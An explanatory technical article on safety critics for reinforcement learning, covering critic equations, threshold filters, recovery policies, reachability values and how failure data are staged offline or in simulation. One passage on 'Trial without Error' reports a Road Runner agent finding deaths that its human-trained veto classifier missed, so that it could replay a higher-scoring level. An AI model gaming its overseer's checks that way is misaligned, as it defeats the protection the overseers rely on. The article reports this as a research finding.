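# Training Safety Critics for Reinforcement Learning: Offline Datasets and Simulated Failures

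## What a safety critic is and where its data can come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a possible action is to end in failure, such as a robot falling over or a tank overflowing, given the agent's current situation. The agent can then reject a risky action before taking it. Most of the research comes from robotics and industrial control, where trial and error can break the real machine.

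A safety critic learns about failure from examples of failure. Researchers have mostly taken these examples from a fixed record of past behaviour (an offline dataset) or from a simulator, where a failure wastes only computing time. Much of the critic's accuracy depends on which source is used.

### States, actions and a second score

A state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the liquid level and concentrations in a tank, or a robot's joint angles and speeds. In each state the agent picks an action, using a rule called its policy. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and gives the agent a reward. A transition records the state, action, reward and next state for one such step. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there, the process is a Markov decision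 process.

A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. Safety critics build on the version written Q(s, a), which gives the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. A reward n steps away is usually multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

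A constrained Markov decision process represents danger as a cost separate from the reward. The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. A designer could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, objected that the designer then doesn't know how large the remaining risk is. They also gave the example of a chemical plant where the reward is the yield. It seemed wrong to them to measure an explosion that could kill people on the same scale as yield.

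For a safety critic, the cost is usually a failure indicator I(s), which is 1 if state s counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. This is much easier for people to supply than a graded measure of danger, since anyone can see that a robot has fallen, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) had a simulated gripper pull one block out from among others, and counted a failure once any block had tilted by 15 degrees. On a real surgical robot, they trained a neural network to detect collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions, so the indicator was itself learned and could be wrong.

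### The critic's equation

Suppose that an episode ends at the first failure. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and the average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Geibel and Wysotzki used this observation to turn a probability of failure into an ordinary value function, which standard reinforcement-learning methods can estimate. In the notation of Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, with the subscripts left out, the equation is

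Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over both. If s is already a failure, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the risk is 1. If s is not a failure, the first term is 0 and the risk is γ times the average risk one step later. When γ = 1, the risk is the probability that the agent ever fails. When γ is below 1, it is a discounted failure probability, which is never higher than the true one. For example, an action that leads to certain failure on the next step gets the value γ rather than 1.

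To train the critic, the learner takes a recorded transition, computes the right-hand side from the critic's current estimate for the next state, and moves the left-hand side a little towards the result. Information about a failure therefore spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it.

### A cart near a drop

As an example, suppose a cart stands k steps from a drop, on a platform that extends forever in the other direction. The driver can choose "in", which moves the cart one step away from the drop, or "out", which moves it one step nearer. Whatever the driver chooses, the cart slips one step nearer with probability 0.1. We set γ = 1 and consider a careful driver who always chooses "in".

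Let r be the chance that this driver, starting one step from the drop, ever falls. Either the cart slips at once, with probability 0.1, or it reaches two steps away, with probability 0.9. From two steps it has to lose one step and then another, and since the platform looks the same from everywhere, each loss has chance r. So

r = 0.1 + 0.9 r²

which has two solutions, 1 and 1/9. The second is the right one. The chance of falling within one step is 0.1, within three steps 0.109 and within five steps 0.1106, and the series creeps up to 1/9 without passing it. By the same reasoning the chance from k steps away is (1/9)ᵏ.

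(The other solution is not just a curiosity of algebra. A critic that gives risk 1 to every state and action satisfies the equation perfectly when γ = 1 on this endless platform. Any γ below 1 rules it out.)

If the driver chooses "out" once and is careful afterwards, the cart ends up one step nearer for certain, since the slip goes the same way. That gives the full set of values:

| Steps from the drop | Risk of "in" | Risk of "out" |
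|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

These numbers belong to the careful driver. For someone who always chooses "out", every entry in the table would be 1.

### What an agent does with the number

The simplest way to use a safety critic is to reject any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues sample a batch of candidate actions from the policy, discard those whose risk is above the threshold, and choose among the rest according to their probability under the policy. In the cart example, a threshold of 0.05 blocks "out" at two steps and allows it at three.

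This protection is weaker than it looks, because the value 0.012 for "out" at three steps is correct only if the driver is careful from then on. A driver who wants to be at the edge goes "out" whenever the filter allows it and "in" otherwise. He moves back and forth between three steps and two, occasionally slips to one, and falls on average 200 steps after first reaching two. Training the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy removes the mismatch. Srinivasan and colleagues train it that way, although their stated concern is the opposite one, that data from reckless early policies can make a cautious action look dangerous because of what the agent did next.

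Another approach leaves every action available but penalizes risk. During training, the learner subtracts a penalty λ(Q(s, a) − ε) from the policy's score, where ε is the risk threshold and λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. λ rises while the policy's estimated risk is above the threshold and falls while it is below. Suppose "out" earns 1 more unit of reward than "in". Two steps from the drop, "out" adds about 0.099 of risk, so with λ = 10 its extra penalty is about 0.99 and the policy still chooses "out". With λ = 11 the extra penalty is about 1.09, and the policy switches to "in". One step from the drop, "out" adds 0.889 of risk, and the policy chooses "in" with either value of λ.

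Geibel and Wysotzki showed that this approach is close to the fixed penalty they had criticised. If reward and risk have the same discount, then for any fixed weight on risk, the best policies are exactly those of an agent that receives a fixed penalty when it fails. So the separate critic does not produce policies that a fixed penalty could not, but it lets the designer see the risk and set the weight accordingly instead of guessing.

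The critic's risk estimate can also determine which policy acts. Thananjeyan and colleagues train one policy for the task and a separate recovery policy only to reduce the estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This is attractive when the task policy proposes few safe actions, because a filter can only choose among the actions it gets.

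Sometimes the filter rejects every action. One step from the drop, for example, "in" has risk 0.111 and "out" has risk 1, both above a threshold of 0.05. In such cases, Srinivasan and colleagues have the agent take the action with the lowest estimated risk. In their experiments, this action typically steadied the robot, but the agent earned little further reward in that episode. This choice depends only on the order of the estimates, so an agent whose critic doubled every risk below one half would still pick "in". With the threshold filter, the same critic would wrongly block many actions.

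### Early work

Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state, and looked for the best policy whose risk stays below a limit set by the user. In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a six-by-six grid with failure cells along two sides. Moves went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, and the risk limit was 0.13. The policy that ignored risk earned 0.46 on average and broke the limit in two cells. The safest policy stayed within the limit everywhere and earned only slightly less, 0.442, partly because of how they laid out the grid. Their algorithm started from the safest policy and gradually increased the weight on reward until any further increase would have broken the limit. They also tried controlling a tank with random inflows, whose level had to stay within fixed bounds.

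Gas turbines motivated the work of Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Giving a turbine more fuel produces more power, but it also causes humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a set level, and pointed out that many states in their simulation look fine but lead inevitably to a fatal transition. These are doomed states, in which failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided.

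Their published equations are simple enough to work through by hand. If an operator starts at half fuel with the humming at its minimum and raises the fuel by 0.05 at every step, the humming reaches 0.98 at fuel 0.85. Cutting the fuel steadily from there still avoids failure. One more increase brings the fuel to 0.90 and the humming to 1.76. That step earns a reward of about 3.1, far above the fatal level of −1, but the humming now grows too fast for fuel cuts to stop it. Even if the operator cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the fourth cut ends in failure. No check on the current reward would catch this, so a critic has to estimate the future.

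Hans and colleagues combined a learned safety function with a backup policy, which leads the system back to familiar states and was a forerunner of the recovery policy. The safety function estimated the lowest reward that would follow an action if the backup policy then took over. Using both, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition.

### A critic must see danger to recognise it

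In a sense, that last result shows an agent learning about failure without failing, but it relied on two things that a safety critic often lacks. The agent had a safe backup policy from the start, either an existing controller or one learned from 324 transitions that a teacher provided, though it explored a smaller area with the learned one. It also had a graded reward, which falls as the humming increases, so it could learn from near misses. A failure indicator is 0 both for a cart that stopped one step from the drop and for one that never came close, so it doesn't distinguish near misses from safer outcomes.

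Srinivasan and colleagues write that learning to be safe "requires visiting unsafe states". If a log contains only cart rides in which nobody fell, and the critic's estimates all start at 0, the critic's equation makes every training target 0 as well. The critic then fits the data perfectly but rates "out" at one step from the drop as harmless.

Collecting more data from the careful driver helps very little. The driver falls in one ride out of 729 when starting three steps away, and in one out of 59,049 when starting five steps away. All of these falls happen after the driver chooses "in" and slips. The driver never chooses "out", so the log has no data on what that action does.

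### Three questions about the data

A safety critic therefore needs data from failures, and the practical questions are what fails, where, and who initiates the failure. Possible sources listed by Srinivasan and colleagues include a robot with a human standing by, a robot that moves slowly, a simulation, and existing records of car accidents. The usual division into "offline" and "simulated" data sorts these sources badly because the categories overlap. Data is offline if the learner cannot add to it and simulated if the events did not happen in the real system, so a log saved from a simulator is both. It is clearer to ask three separate questions.

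If the learner can add to the data, it can try an action that the critic wrongly rates as safe, see what happens, and correct the estimate. With a fixed dataset, the mistake stays until someone collects more data.

The failures in a safety critic's training data can be accidental or staged. Accidents are rare in competent operation, and they reflect whatever the agent or operator was trying to do at the time. People can stage as many failures as they need, but only of the kinds they think of.

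The failures in a safety critic's training data can come from the real system or from a simulator. Failures on the real system have accurate physics but lead to repair costs. Simulation avoids those costs, but its failures are only as realistic as the simulator's physics.

The answers combine freely, but some combinations matter more than others in practice:

- Fixed, accidental and real: the records of car accidents. Nobody has to crash another car, but nobody can replay a crash with a different turn of the wheel either.
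- Fixed, staged and real: Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the arm of their surgical robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. This gave 6,000 transitions, 649 of them with a violation, a far higher share than a competent controller would produce.
- Fixed, staged and simulated: for the task with the blocks, the same team used a simple controller that guided the gripper towards the target and added random noise once it was close, to make toppling likely. Of 20,000 transitions, 363 contained a violation.
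- Extendable, accidental and simulated: Srinivasan and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot fall while it learned to walk at a modest speed, and trained the critic as the falls came in. "Accidental" is a slight stretch, since their method deliberately favours actions just below the risk threshold in order to probe the boundary.
- Extendable, accidental and real: once their surgical robot began learning its task, Thananjeyan and colleagues went on updating the critic after every step, and the new data included collisions in which the recovery policy never took over, because the critic had rated the task policy's action as safe enough.

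The two entries for the surgical robot describe the same critic at different times. It first learned from a fixed set of staged collisions and later from the robot's own accidents, so calling it only offline or only online would leave out part of its training.

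## What the critic is trained to predict

Instead of the discounted failure probability, some safety critics predict whether the agent will fail within a few steps, whether a human overseer would step in, or how close the agent will come to failure. Each target needs its own labels and gives a different amount of warning.

A car approaching a line it must not cross makes a good test. At each step the driver either holds the speed or brakes, which lowers it by 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed in metres. Stopping from speed 10 therefore takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 metres. Suppose the car is 54 metres from the line at speed 10. If the driver brakes at every step from now on, the car stops 9 metres short. If he holds the speed for one step first, the car is 44 metres away, still at speed 10, and will cross the line whatever he does. Even if he then brakes at every step, it crosses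 nine steps later at a speed of 1. The car is in a doomed state throughout those nine steps, so a useful critic has to reject "hold" at 54 metres.

### Failure at the next step or within k steps

The simplest target is the probability that the next state is a failure, P(I(s′) = 1 | s, a). A classifier can learn it by supervised learning from transitions with failure labels. In the car example, the classifier's first warning comes one step before the line, long after crossing it became unavoidable. Srinivasan and colleagues decided against such a classifier because a critic has to account for later steps.

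A classifier can look further ahead if its label covers the next k steps:

F(s) = P(a failure occurs within k steps of s)

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a critic of this kind because an agent that has learned to avoid catastrophes no longer has any in its recent experience, and further training can make it forget how to avoid them. They kept separate stores of dangerous and safe states. When an episode ended in catastrophe, its last k states went into the danger store and the earlier ones into the safe store. They trained the classifier on equal numbers from each and penalized the agent by λF(s′) for entering state s′, where F(s′) is the classifier's estimate of how dangerous the state is and λ is a fixed weight.

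The choice of the horizon k mattered a great deal. The first experiments in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, used a short horizon. Some runs survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the classifier gave a warning for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when it was already too late to save the pole. The final setting was k = 20.

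In the car example, k must be at least 9, or the state at 44 metres will be labelled safe when the driver brakes from there. But a long horizon can also label a state dangerous when the driver could still have stopped, because the label depends only on what he did. If he starts 100 metres away and never brakes, then with k = 20 every state on the way is labelled dangerous, including the six between 100 and 50 metres from which he could have stopped.

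F also overstates the probability of danger when dangerous states are rare and training samples both stores equally. If one state in a hundred belongs in the danger store, equal sampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so a state with a true risk of 1% gets a score of 0.5. This matters little when F is used in a penalty, because the designer tunes the penalty's weight, but it would make a risk threshold such as 5% meaningless.

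### A human overseer's vetoes

Both classifiers learn from failures that actually happened. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used labels that don't require any failures. A person watched an agent learn to play an Atari game and replaced every action that looked catastrophic with a safe one. A classifier then learned to predict the probability that the person would block action a in state s, and took over the blocking once it did well on held-out examples.

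To keep the miss rate low, "Trial without Error" suggests starting with a very low threshold on the classifier's output, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. In Pong, where the bottom of the screen was off limits, the classifier needed only 120 examples of catastrophic actions, and the agent learned the game without causing a catastrophe. The agent also caused no catastrophes in Space Invaders, where shooting its own barriers counted as catastrophic.

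Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The agent could therefore score more by dying in ways the classifier did not recognise. After 16 million frames it found one, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. The death rate was 0.005 per frame without any oversight and 0.002 with the classifier. It fell to 0.0001 after the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels.

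The games were chosen so that every catastrophe was "locally avoidable", meaning a player could still prevent it just before it happened. The overseer therefore only had to notice when a catastrophe was imminent. An overseer of the car would also have to know its braking distance, because one who waits to intervene until the line looks close will teach the classifier to block too late.

The labour also grows quickly as the agent improves, because catastrophic actions become rarer. In Pong, the overseer needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 showed a catastrophic action, so collecting 120 catastrophic actions took a little over four hours. If the agent had tried such actions only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same number would have taken 110 days.

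Later work uses the veto differently. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the human's correction does not have to be good. In the system that *UniIntervene++* itself proposes, a second agent learns alongside the first and decides when to intervene and which correction to make, with a person as a backstop.

### Failure probability, discounts and thresholds

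The discounted failure probability covers all future steps, so the designer doesn't have to choose a horizon, but in practice the discount acts as one by lowering the scores of distant failures. With γ = 0.9, a certain failure ten steps away scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. "Hold" at 54 metres gets this score if the driver brakes from then on, so a filter with a threshold of 0.4 allows it. The filter also allows braking at 44 metres, which scores 0.39. It does not reject every action until 35 metres, two steps after the mistake.

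In general, a critic with threshold ε flags a failure that is certain to occur in n steps only if γⁿ > ε. For ε = 0.4, this means at most 8 steps ahead with γ = 0.9, and at most 91 with γ = 0.99. The delay is harmless if the agent can still avoid the failure when the warning comes. The horizon set by γ and ε must therefore be longer than the time the system can spend in states from which failure is unavoidable, much like k in Lipton's classifier.

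Lowering the threshold also lengthens the horizon, but it makes the filter stricter about everything else. A score of 0.35 can mean a certain failure in ten steps, or a 39% chance of failure at the next step and none afterwards, and no threshold can separate the two. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* that discounting reduces accuracy, that designers compensate with cautious thresholds, and that these thresholds restrict exploration.

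A threshold of exactly 0 would avoid the problem, because multiplying a positive failure probability by γⁿ leaves it positive. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the discounted and undiscounted values of a related quantity, the chance that a fixed policy safely reaches a set of safe states, are also non-zero in the same states. But a neural network rarely outputs exactly 0, and every state on the slippery platform from the cart example has some risk.

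### Cumulative cost against a budget

The limit in a constrained Markov decision process has the form

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ)] ≤ d

Here c is the cost of each state and d is the budget. The critic is trained on transitions labelled with their costs, and learns to predict the expected total cost that follows each action. This target suits harms that add up, such as wear or energy use.

A limit on total cost can permit a catastrophe unless the episode ends at the first failure. If the car incurs a cost of 1 for each step past the line and the limit is 5, it can spend three steps there in every episode without exceeding the limit. Ending the episode at the first crossing turns the total cost back into a failure probability. This only partly solves the problem, because the limit applies to an average over starting states. A policy that always crashes from one start in ten and never from the others satisfies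 a limit of 0.1. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, call such limits soft constraints and consider them insufficient where even a single violation is unacceptable.

A designer with a budget for whole episodes still needs a threshold for single actions. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, derive one from the other. If χ is the permitted failure rate and V̂ is the rate in the previous round of training, their threshold is

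ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂)

With γ = 0.99, a limit of 10% and a recent failure rate of 5%, ε is only 0.0005. If more than 10% of recent episodes failed, ε is negative, so no true probability can be below it, and the agent falls back on the action with the lowest estimated risk. The discount therefore affects the threshold here as well, and the critic must be far more precise for a threshold of 0.0005 than for one of 0.4.

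### Distance to failure

Control engineers usually ask a different question, which is how far from failure the system can stay. Let l(s) be the signed distance to failure, positive outside the failure region and negative inside it. The value of a state is then the best that any policy can do at its worst moment:

V(s) = max over policies of min over time of l(sₜ)

Large values are now good, and a negative value means failure is unavoidable. For the car, V is 9 at 54 metres and −1 at 44 metres, so the sign identifies the state where failure has become unavoidable, nine steps before the crossing. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes such values from a model of the system, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical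 limit at about five variables.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the value learnable from transitions, and applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}

Without the discount, the equation would be V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}, which means that the worst moment is either now or later. Tayal and colleagues point out that any sufficiently low constant satisfies this version, just as a constant risk of 1 satisfied the critic's equation on the endless platform. The discount again leaves a single solution. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step, so with probability 1 − γ only the present distance counts.

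On that reading, the discount makes a state look safer than it is, because the episode may end before the agent reaches the failure. The car at 9 metres and speed 5 needs 10 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid crossing the line, which it will do in four steps. Solving the equation backwards from the crossing with γ = 0.9 gives −0.9 at 0 metres, −0.61 at 2 metres, −0.05 at 5 metres and +0.86 at 9 metres. The value at 9 metres is positive, so even a critic that has learned its target perfectly rates the car as safe. At 44 metres and speed 10, where the car also cannot stop in time, γ = 0.99 still gives +0.62, and γ must be around 0.999 to make the value negative.

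Hsu and colleagues proved that discounting errs only toward pessimism in a related problem, in which the agent must also reach a goal. An episode that stops early has not reached the goal, so the discount can only lower the critic's estimate of success. They note that the safety-only equation has no such guarantee. In practice, their networks were still often wrong. In a simulated lunar landing, the rate of false successes was 20%. These were states where the network predicted a safe landing but the learned policy did not achieve one.

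Researchers still disagree about the discount. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Fisac and colleagues' use of it ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that preserves the correct boundary between reachable and unreachable states, and reports that its solutions closely match conventional ones in numerical experiments.

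Random disturbances can make worst-case targets uninformative. On the slippery platform, the cart slips every time in the worst case, so no state counts as safe. A failure probability of 0.001 at three steps is more useful there. The worst case is informative when the disturbances are small enough for good control to overcome.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts how quickly the system may approach danger. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control. A smooth function B, which is at least 0 on a chosen safe set and negative outside it, is a control barrier function if for every state

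max over u of [∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + κ(B(x))] ≥ 0

The first term in the brackets is the rate at which B changes, and κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. So B is allowed to fall quickly far from the boundary, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. Under the condition, a control that meets this limit always exists. A system that starts in the safe set and always uses such a control never leaves the set.

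For a car, distance minus braking distance works as a barrier function, but distance alone does not, because braking takes time to change how fast the distance shrinks. In continuous time, with distance d, speed v and a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s², this function is B = d − v²/2. If κ(B) = 0.1B and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the condition requires no braking at 150 metres, half the maximum at 100 metres, and 90% of it at 60 metres.

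A controller can apply the condition by choosing, at every moment, the permitted control closest to the one the task policy proposes. This produces gradual braking, whereas a threshold filter waits and then intervenes abruptly. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) criticises such late switching as jittery when the task policy keeps steering the system towards the boundary.

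B is hard to find. Engineers often design it by hand, which takes detailed knowledge of the system and can exclude much of the truly safe region. A reachability value can serve as B, and Tayal and colleagues learn one from recorded data. Their method does not need f and g during training, but the controller needs them at run time to calculate how each control would change B.

### Risk belongs to a policy

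An action's failure probability depends on what the agent does afterwards. A driver who picks "in" or "out" at random moves the cart nearer to the drop with probability 0.55 and away from it with probability 0.45, so the cart eventually falls. With γ = 1, the careful action "in" at two steps from the drop therefore has risk 1 if the random driver continues from there, but 0.012 if the careful driver does.

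A dataset often mixes several policies, for example because it contains everything an agent did while learning. Suppose the random and careful drivers contribute equally in every state, and the critic treats them as one driver who goes "out" a quarter of the time. From one step away, this driver falls with probability 0.48. The risk of "in" becomes 0.149 at two steps and 0.072 at three, so a threshold of 0.05 blocks the careful action in both places. At two steps, an agent that drives carefully would have about a twelfth of the risk its critic estimates.

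Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training on data from the filtered policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compute the training target using a next action from the current policy rather than from the log. This allows the learner to reuse old data, but the critic must then evaluate actions that the log may not contain.

A third approach assumes the safest possible continuation:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

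The log now only has to show where each action leads. Even the random driver's rides give 0.012 for "in" at two steps, provided that they cover both actions well and the critic's estimates start at 0. The estimate is optimistic if the agent does not take the safest action afterwards, so it fits best when a recovery policy can take that action.

Castellano and colleagues used this form with γ = 1 in systems without randomness, where every state-action pair is either safe (0) or doomed (1). The equation then has several solutions. They proved that every solution except the one labeling everything unsafe identifies a set of states in which the agent can stay forever without failing. To avoid the useless solution, they gave the learner some examples already known to be safe. In a preliminary test on an inverted pendulum, their critic did better than Fisac and colleagues' critic.

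Reachability values can also describe a given policy. The learner replaces the maximum over actions with the policy's action, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) does for humanoid robots. Rao and colleagues observe that the states from which one policy stays safe always lie within the largest safe set. A critic trained this way on logged actions is therefore pessimistic, as with the pooled drivers. If the people in the log braked late, it will classify as unsafe some states from which earlier braking would have worked.

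### What the labels allow

| Target | Label on each example | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at the next step | Failure or not | None |
| Failure within k steps | Failure or not, over the next k steps | Unbroken sequences of states |
| Human veto | Blocked or not | A person watching the agent act |
| Failure probability of a policy | Failure or not | Data from that policy, or estimates for its actions |
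| Failure probability with the safest continuation | Failure or not | Data on the alternative actions |
| Cumulative cost | Cost of the step | A budget, and the same data as for a policy's failure probability |
| Reachability value | Signed distance to failure | Data on the alternative actions |
| Control barrier function | Signed distance, or examples of safe and unsafe states | A dynamics model at run time |

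A record of transitions with failure labels is thus enough for most of the probability targets, as long as it includes the relevant actions. The exceptions in the first column are the veto, which needs a person present, and the last two targets, which normally need a measure of the distance to failure. Geometry gives the distance to an obstacle, but it is harder to measure how close a robot's grip is to dropping a cup. Bharadhwaj and colleagues criticize Fisac and colleagues' method for requiring knowledge of all the unsafe states.

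The distance is less essential than it seems. If l(s) is −1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, Fisac and colleagues' equation gives the negative of the failure probability under the safest continuation. With γ = 0.9, the doomed car at 9 metres then scores −0.66, compared with +0.86 using the true distance, so failure labels can even do better on a doomed state. The distance adds information from near misses, which a failure indicator leaves out. A critic trained on a log in which every car stopped in time would have to extrapolate to find where the value turns negative, but the distances would at least indicate the direction of the danger.

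More interaction with the environment helps with every target, but it is hard to collect. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that learned reachability values take many samples to become accurate, which is a problem when the agent has to stay safe while collecting them.

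## Training on a fixed dataset that contains failures

An agent that learns about danger only from its own failures will cause damage while it learns. Researchers can instead record failures beforehand, train the critic on them, and only then let the agent act. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues did this for six simulated tasks and a surgical robot.

### The training loop

The learner trains the critic on a list of transitions, using the state, action, next state and failure label from each, but not the reward. The data therefore don't have to include successful attempts at the task, and data recorded during one task can be reused for another in the same environment.

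The label can refer to the state where the transition starts, as in the critic's equation, or to the state it leads to. If it refers to the starting state and the recording stops at the moment of failure, no transition starts in a failed state, so every label is 0 and the critic can't learn from the failures. To avoid this, the recording must run for one more step, or the labels must refer to the next state.

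Next, the learner draws a random batch of transitions, in which failures are often rare. A random batch of 256 transitions from the block task's dataset contains four or five violations on average.

For each transition in the batch, the learner computes a target from the critic's equation, which requires a risk estimate for the next state. The learner takes this estimate from a target network, a delayed copy of the critic whose parameters move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current critic's after each training step. If the learner used the current critic instead, each update would also shift the targets for nearby states, and errors could compound.

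Suppose the data contain one cart ride that goes "out" from three steps away until the cart falls, that γ = 0.9, and that the policy always chooses "out". The critic first learns that the drop itself has risk 1. Once the copy has caught up, the target for "out" at one step becomes 0.9. The target at two steps then rises to 0.81, and later the one at three steps to 0.729, each after the copy has caught up again. Thananjeyan and colleagues used τ = 0.005 in most tasks, a lag of about 200 training steps, and τ = 0.0002 in the task with the blocks, a lag of about 5,000 steps. Pretraining lasted only 10,000 steps, so in the blocks task the copy's initial parameters still had a weight of about 14% at the end.

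The learner then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the targets. In *Recovery RL*, the critic's last layer can only output numbers between 0 and 1, so the estimates are always valid probabilities. *Recovery RL* also trains two critics and uses the higher estimate, which makes the result slightly pessimistic.

The recovery policy learns from the same batches. For each recorded state, the learner adjusts the policy's action so that the critic assigns it a lower risk. The failure labels affect the policy only through the critic, so if the critic wrongly gives an action a low risk, the policy will learn to choose it. This error is most likely for actions that are missing from the data.

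Thananjeyan and colleagues also tried a recovery policy that plans. They trained a model on the recorded data to predict the next state. At each step, the planner uses this model to simulate 400 candidate action sequences, adds the critic's risk estimates along each one, and refines the best candidates. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total.

### Staging the failures

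The simulated tasks were two navigation problems with obstacles, a maze, a second maze in which the agent received only camera images, and two versions of the block task, one with a moving arm that the gripper also had to avoid. The surgical robot also relied on a camera and had to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles.

In the navigation tasks, the team staged failures by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle, as they had with the surgical robot. In both block tasks, they used noisy control near the blocks. They wanted to show many different ways of failing.

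| Task | Transitions | With a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Blocks | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Blocks with a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

Steering straight at an obstacle caused violations in 6 to 17% of transitions, while noise near the blocks caused violations in less than 5%.

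### Two policies and two records of each step

After pretraining, the agent starts learning its task, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rejects an action. The agent stores two records of each step, which can differ.

Suppose the task policy proposes "out" two steps from the drop, and the recovery policy goes "in" instead, which takes the cart to three steps. The critic's record contains "in", the action the cart took, but the task policy's record contains "out", as if "out" had moved the cart away from the drop. That entry would mislead the critic, which would learn that "out" is safe. It is useful to the task policy because it shows that the cart moves back from the drop when the policy proposes "out" and the recovery policy overrules it. If the record contained "in", the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. In an experiment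 without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

Relabelling treats the recovery policy as part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever the learner updates the critic or the recovery policy. The same proposed action can then have different results at different times. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that learning in a changing environment is hard to analyse, and that their argument for steady improvement holds only if the changes stop after pretraining.

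### What Recovery RL achieved

The team scored each method by the ratio of successes to violations over all of the agent's own learning, adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. In simulation, they averaged ten runs with different random seeds, and Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the surgical robot, with three runs per method, it was 3 times as high, but they compared it only with an agent without constraints and one with an adjustable penalty on risk.

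The ratio is sensitive when failures are rare, since a single violation halves the score of an agent that had none. It also leaves out the staged violations. But the other methods usually completed the task about as often as Recovery RL and caused many more violations, so Recovery RL's advantage does not come only from how the ratio is defined.

Four of the five earlier safety methods in the simulated comparison used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL. The gap between them and Recovery RL therefore measures the benefit of a separate recovery policy, not of the staged data. To measure the benefit of the data, the team removed parts of the method in the block task. Performance fell sharply when they removed pretraining, but much less when they stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the agent's own learning.

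Recovery RL also needed little data on the block task. It still performed well with 1,000 staged transitions instead of 20,000, and became clearly worse only below that. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the full one, it contained about 18. This is encouraging for settings where collecting failures causes damage, but the result comes from one task, and the staged failures happened exactly where the agent would later work.

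The recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of the remaining violations in the block task and more than 80% in the maze. The critic had predicted these failures, but the recovery policy could not prevent them. The team suggests that the critic could call a human for help in such cases. Using the planner instead of the directly trained recovery policy considerably improved results in the block task, perhaps because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

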